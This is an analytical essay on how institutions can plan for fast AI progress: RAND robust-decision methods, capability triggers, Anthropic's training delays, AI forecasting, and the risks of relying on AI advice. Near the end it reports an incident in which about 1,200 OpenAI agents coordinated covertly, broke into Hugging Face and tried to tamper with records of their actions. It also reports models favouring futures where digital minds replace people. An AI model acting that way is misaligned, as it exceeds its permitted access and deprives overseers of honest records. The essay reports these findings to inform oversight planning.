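The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have much more time than these examples suggest. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Early factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt factories around many small motors. Regulation and caution slow adoption further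 in fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine.

There is good evidence that people and institutions can be slow to adopt new technology. In Anthropic's experiment, free access to Claude Code raised the share of social scientists who used AI for analysis by only seven percentage points. The US government gave its own agencies eleven years to adopt the new encryption standards. If AI has to spread through hospitals, schools and tax offices before it changes them, wages are unlikely to collapse within a single budget period, and pension managers can see lifespans rising before their funds run out of money. Chan and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

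But some discoveries can cause widespread harm even when hardly anyone adopts them. If a few people learn how to break a common encryption method, everyone who relies on it is at risk, whether or not they have ever used AI. A pathogen designed by one laboratory could put people at risk in the same way. Slow institutions make these dangers worse because they take longer to adopt remedies.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers face obstacles too, and that defenders can use the same AI. The encryption case supports both points. Officials saw no immediate widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the government, restricted access to them, and kept their methods secret. Defenders got a head start because the companies with the most capable models chose to help them.

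It is uncertain how long that head start will last. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and Chinese models trail American ones by about seven. If similar gaps applied to cryptography, others could find the same weaknesses by about the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to have moved their own systems by then, but the first federal deadline in the June order was 2030. The real gaps could be longer because the companies used unreleased models, or shorter because others now know the weaknesses exist.

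## How can people plan for discoveries they cannot foresee?

The officials in charge of switching to new encryption don't know whether their head start will last months or years, but they can still look for a plan that works tolerably well in either case. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American policy research institute, described a method for finding such plans in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which planners cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

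### Choosing a plan without a forecast

Lempert and his colleagues start with a plan and search for futures in which it would fail, whereas planners usually predict the most likely future and then choose the best plan for it. A computer model calculates how the plan would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. The planners then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it and run the model again. They need to agree on which failures are worth paying to prevent, but not on which future is most likely.

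RAND researchers later tried this with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, less of it reached the groundwater, and climate change cut the supply of imported water, all at the same time. Managers who disagreed about the climate could still agree on cheap measures that would help in that case, and on what to watch for.

The same reasoning applies on a much smaller scale. Suppose a university is choosing between three plans for ten years of research spending. Plan A is a specialised laboratory that is worth building only if AI progress is slow. Plan B relies on rented equipment and AI systems. Plan C is a simpler laboratory that researchers can convert to other uses. The table gives invented payoffs for each plan, along with its regret, which is how much better the best plan would have done in the same future.

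| Plan | Payoff if AI progress is slow | Payoff if it is fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: specialised laboratory | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B: rented equipment and AI | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C: convertible laboratory | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

C isn't the best plan in either future, but it is never far behind. It also does well for a planner who is willing to use probabilities. If *p* is the chance of fast progress, the expected payoffs are

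*A: 10 − 10p  B: 3 + 5p  C: 8 − 2p*

C has the highest expected payoff whenever *p* is between 25% and 71%. The university's planners could therefore disagree widely about AI and still choose the same plan. If they settled on a *p* of one in three, C would be worth 7.3 on average, A 6.7 and B 4.7.

But a small worst-case regret doesn't always make a hedge a good choice. If C's payoffs were only 5 and 4, its largest regret would be 5, still the smallest of the three, but whatever the probabilities, either A or B would have a higher expected payoff. Compromises between two plans often have this problem, because half a laboratory may have much less than half the value of a whole one.

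The method also can't test a plan against a future that nobody has thought of. Planners can sometimes get around this by using conditional predictions to test the plan against a discovery's effects instead of the discovery itself.

### Keeping a country's options open

RAND researchers have applied similar thinking to American policy on superintelligence. They recommend a "Freedom of Action" strategy, according to Jack Clark of Anthropic in his newsletter *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). The United States would spend money now so that it can choose among very different policies later, once it knows more.

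The researchers describe seven of these policies. In three of them, people learn to live with superintelligence: the United States could dominate its development, share the work with a group of countries that includes China, or coordinate informally with others while preparing for accidents. Another three try to prevent it or survive it, through a global halt that countries can verify, threats to destroy foreign AI programmes, or self-sustaining settlements as a last resort. The seventh is to go as fast as possible and trust markets to make AI safe. The best choice depends on five things that nobody knows:

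| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building it becomes more attractive | Restrain it, or protect people in other ways |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation is possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms to the rest |
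| Can technology controls stop other programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Rivals can press ahead without fear |

Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, so a strategy designed for just one would be risky. The researchers propose spending on things that would be useful in many of the 32. For example, the government would need to know how much computing power other countries have whether it wanted to sign a treaty with them or threaten them. The researchers also recommend AI safety research, changes to national security agencies and plans for responding to crises.

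Clark concludes that all this would require a lot of money but gives no figure. The university example shows how to set a limit. If the university could keep both A and B available until it knew how fast AI was progressing, it would get 10 in the slow future and 8 in the fast one. That is 2 more than C in each case, so it should pay up to 2 for that option. Likewise, a country should pay no more for its options than it would gain by choosing later.

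Keeping options open is harder when pursuing one makes another less feasible. If the United States spent several years suppressing China's AI industry, China would be less likely to join it in developing superintelligence. Waiting also limits the options, because a global halt becomes harder to arrange once many countries have dangerous systems. Even if a government delays announcing a strategy, its actions in the meantime make some strategies easier and others harder.

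Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest a narrower approach that draws on how the Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Being second for a while would then not be a disaster, and leaders who believed that would have less reason to start a conflict out of fear of losing.

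Jackson (2026), another RAND researcher, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could even be an advantage. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using advanced AI, so what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the losses they cause. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 10 units a year once it starts, but the first loses 4 of them to accidents and the second loses only 2. The second country's total benefit catches up eight years after the first country started.

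Eight years is a long time if AI progress is fast, and the leader could use its early lead to pull further ahead. Jackson's argument is most convincing for futures in which AI spreads widely and no country gains a decisive lead, but the table leaves open whether that will happen. Resilience would still limit the damage in the other futures, so it is a good hedge even where it doesn't secure the lead.

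*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, RAND, 2025) recommends beginning with "no-regret" steps. Few steps are strictly free of regret, because a government could always have spent the money on something else, but some come close. For example, training officials to understand the most capable AI systems would be useful under all seven strategies and costs little compared with building data centres.

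### Deciding in advance when to change the plan

A planner who chooses a hedge still has to know when to abandon it. One way is to agree in advance on a trigger, a measurement that will set off a particular response. The trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready in time:

*trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)*

Suppose a government wants new rules in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The length of task AI can complete, which METR calls its time horizon, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a government that needs a year to write and enforce the rules has to start when the horizon reaches about 200 hours, and one that needs two years has to start at about 20 hours. Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, so a government that needs two years is already late.

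Early triggers cause more false alarms, because the trend may slow before the danger arrives, but late triggers may leave no time to act. If being unprepared would do ten times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily, preparing is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 10% likely, provided the preparation works.

Anthropic's safety policy has a trigger that takes expected progress into account. The threshold is AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company announced it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since the earlier one was about a single model and the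 later one was about the direction of the company's research.

Including expectations in the trigger gives people more time to respond, but makes it depend on the company's own judgement. Outsiders can do little to check that judgement because Anthropic has redacted most of the best evidence. The company could also overestimate or underestimate its progress, since competing for customers gives it reasons both to exaggerate and to avoid new restrictions.

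A trigger is also more useful if people decide how to respond before they reach it. *Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI significantly accelerating R&D* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a filing from eight days before the announcement. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still considering changes to the policy to preserve human control and had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding.

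The policy is voluntary and Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes, so it doesn't really bind the company. Anthropic lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent changes make sense when the technology is changing quickly, and some may have made the policy stricter.

Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to take a larger part. They argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so officials have to prepare their responses beforehand. They start with reporting, because existing rules either don't adequately cover how companies use AI for their own research or don't specify what companies must measure. They suggest that companies give governments and independent auditors standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms are improving and how people oversee the systems. Companies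 would also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, because economists need this information to better estimate the returns to research effort.

Auditors could also work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. This would make it harder for a company to choose which figures to publish, but it would not help much if the auditors lacked the expertise to notice what was missing.

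Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. Governments could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research programmes in an emergency, and require companies to test some systems on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues warn that such powers are easy to abuse. For example, a government could slow down every company except one it favoured.

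They also recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control over AI. RAND has used exercises to find out what such plans might need. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary US president. In the scenario, intelligence agencies reported that China would spend $200 billion to build AGI within a year. Then an American company said it had reached AGI itself and asked for government help.

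The participants had to judge whether either claim was true, and their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The same news could therefore lead to very different decisions depending on who took part. Planners can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how to test such a claim and who may act on it.

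RAND has since run 26 games about economic disruption from AI, which Sytsma (2026) describes in another *Infinite Potential* report. Participants identified playbooks they thought governments would need before social legitimacy, economic stability or control over the technology collapsed. Games like these can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't show whether a playbook would work in a real crisis.

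### How much time can pacing buy?

Slowing AI development would give planners more time. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and its protection against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would postpone training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

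Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues with help from existing models. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever the researchers have discovered since November.

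Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect, because it lengthens every round of self-improvement. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping it up as AI took over the company's research would delay full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In the same forecasting model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

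Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a voluntary delay changes a company's plans. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another thought someone at the company would speak out if it faked such a public pause. Both points are reasonable, and inspectors inside the company could determine whether its plans had changed.

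Anthropic may still get what it wanted from the delay. Six more weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a dangerous model, which is worthwhile if it sets progress back by only a few days. But a few days make no difference to a city or a pension fund, and even five months would barely be enough to revise an annual budget.

Most of the changes planners might want to make would take years. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would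 have to wait longer for its benefits. The disagreement depends largely on whether China would accept a deal and whether anyone could verify it, so a prudent institution should not count on having the extra years.

### Can AI forecasters restore foresight?

Better forecasts would also help, and AI might supply them. The Forecasting Research Institute compares people and language models on ForecastBench, a set of questions about events that have not happened yet. It uses the Brier score, which is the average of

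*(probability given − outcome)²*

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. That is like the difference between always giving 72% to what actually happened and always giving 68%.

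In the institute's simplest extrapolation, AI would catch up in about November 2026, with a range of late 2025 to early 2028. Language models have become much more capable since that comparison, so the best AI forecasters may well match the best human forecasters on questions like these by now, but this is a guess based on a year-old trend.

AI can also predict some research results. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, who tested whether human experts and a specially trained AI system could predict which of two ideas for improving language models would work better. The experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while the AI system was right 64% of the time. A laboratory could use such a system to decide what to test first. But people had already thought of both ideas, so the study didn't test whether the system could predict a discovery that nobody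 had imagined.

The university example shows how much a forecast might be worth. Suppose the planners think fast progress has a one in three chance, and an AI forecaster is right 80% of the time, whether progress is slow or fast. If it predicts slow progress, the chance of fast progress falls to 11%, and the university should switch to plan A. If it predicts fast progress, the chance rises to 67%, which is still below 71%, so the university should keep plan C. The forecasts raise the average payoff from 7.3 to 8.0, and perfect forecasts would raise it to 9.3.

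So a forecaster who is right four times out of five provides only a third of the benefit of perfect foresight. When the hedge is already good, even an excellent forecast may add little.

Forecasters also earn their reputations mostly on questions answered within weeks or months. A planner may need to know about 2040, but nobody can check many of an AI system's 14-year forecasts before then. Good short-term results are some evidence that its long-term forecasts are sensible, but that evidence weakens as faster discovery makes the future less like the past.

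### Which decisions can wait for AI advice?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every challenge to future AI, though they accept that putting off hard decisions is sometimes sensible if much better AI advisers will soon be available. Some dangers may arrive before an AI system that is both superintelligent and trustworthy. Some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power, work only if people begin early.

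An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will lead, because each side has a reason to protect itself against losing. Once one company or country is far ahead, it has much less to gain from an agreement, and good advice from AI wouldn't change that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries now. They also want governments to remove rules that make advanced AI needlessly hard to use, so that officials can get its advice when they need it. They want lawyers and philosophers to start work on questions that existing institutions hardly cover, such as the rights of digital beings and who may own resources in space.

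For an ordinary decision, the choice is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose acting now is worth 10 and acting later on better advice is worth 12, but the opportunity might disappear in the meantime. The expected value of waiting is then

*12 × (1 − chance that the opportunity disappears)*

Waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in six. A museum deciding how to display its collection in 2035 can probably wait, but a hospital can't if someone may be copying its patient records today, because later advice won't recover the copies.

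### When planning becomes approval

An institution that relies on AI advice also needs to be able to reject it. This is fairly easy when the advice comes with something people can check, such as a calculation or a proof, and possible when they can try the advice on a small scale first. But nobody can run a trial of a treaty on superintelligence, and by the time its effects are clear it may be too late to change it.

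People who consult several AI systems may not get independent opinions. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) asked models from different companies about AI strategy and the distant future, and found surprisingly similar preferences. The models were relatively accepting of futures in which digital minds replace biological people, sometimes even when the change wasn't voluntary. They also generally accepted people giving up decisions to AI if this made life sufficiently better, but they disagreed more about human authority and enforcing a pause.

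Gundlach's test was small and exploratory. It took about two weeks, was designed to cost less than $20, and did not establish whether different wording would change the answers. But if the similarity is real, it would affect the decisions on which governments might want AI advice, and consulting more systems with the same leanings would add little.

AI systems can also interfere with people's ability to check them. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A planner who relies on an AI system's own account of its reasoning needs to know that neither the system nor anyone else has altered that account. Chan and colleagues add that the problem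 of using AI to oversee other AI reliably is still unsolved.

Even honest and competent advice can reduce planners to approving proposals if there is too much of it. Suppose a planning office has one reviewer, who spends 40 hours a week on proposals. With 100 proposals a week, each gets 24 minutes. If AI raises the number to 1,000, each gets 2.4 minutes, and the reviewer will probably approve whatever looks normal. As people do less of the planning themselves, they may also forget how to recognise a bad plan.

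For routine decisions, the office could examine a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at everything. If one in ten of those 1,000 proposals contains a serious error, a random sample of 50 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one. The office could also add some proposals with deliberate mistakes to test whether its reviewer notices them. Neither method works for a decision that an institution makes only once. In that case, people who can't judge the advice can still ask for a plan they can reverse, and accept a somewhat lower expected benefit in return.
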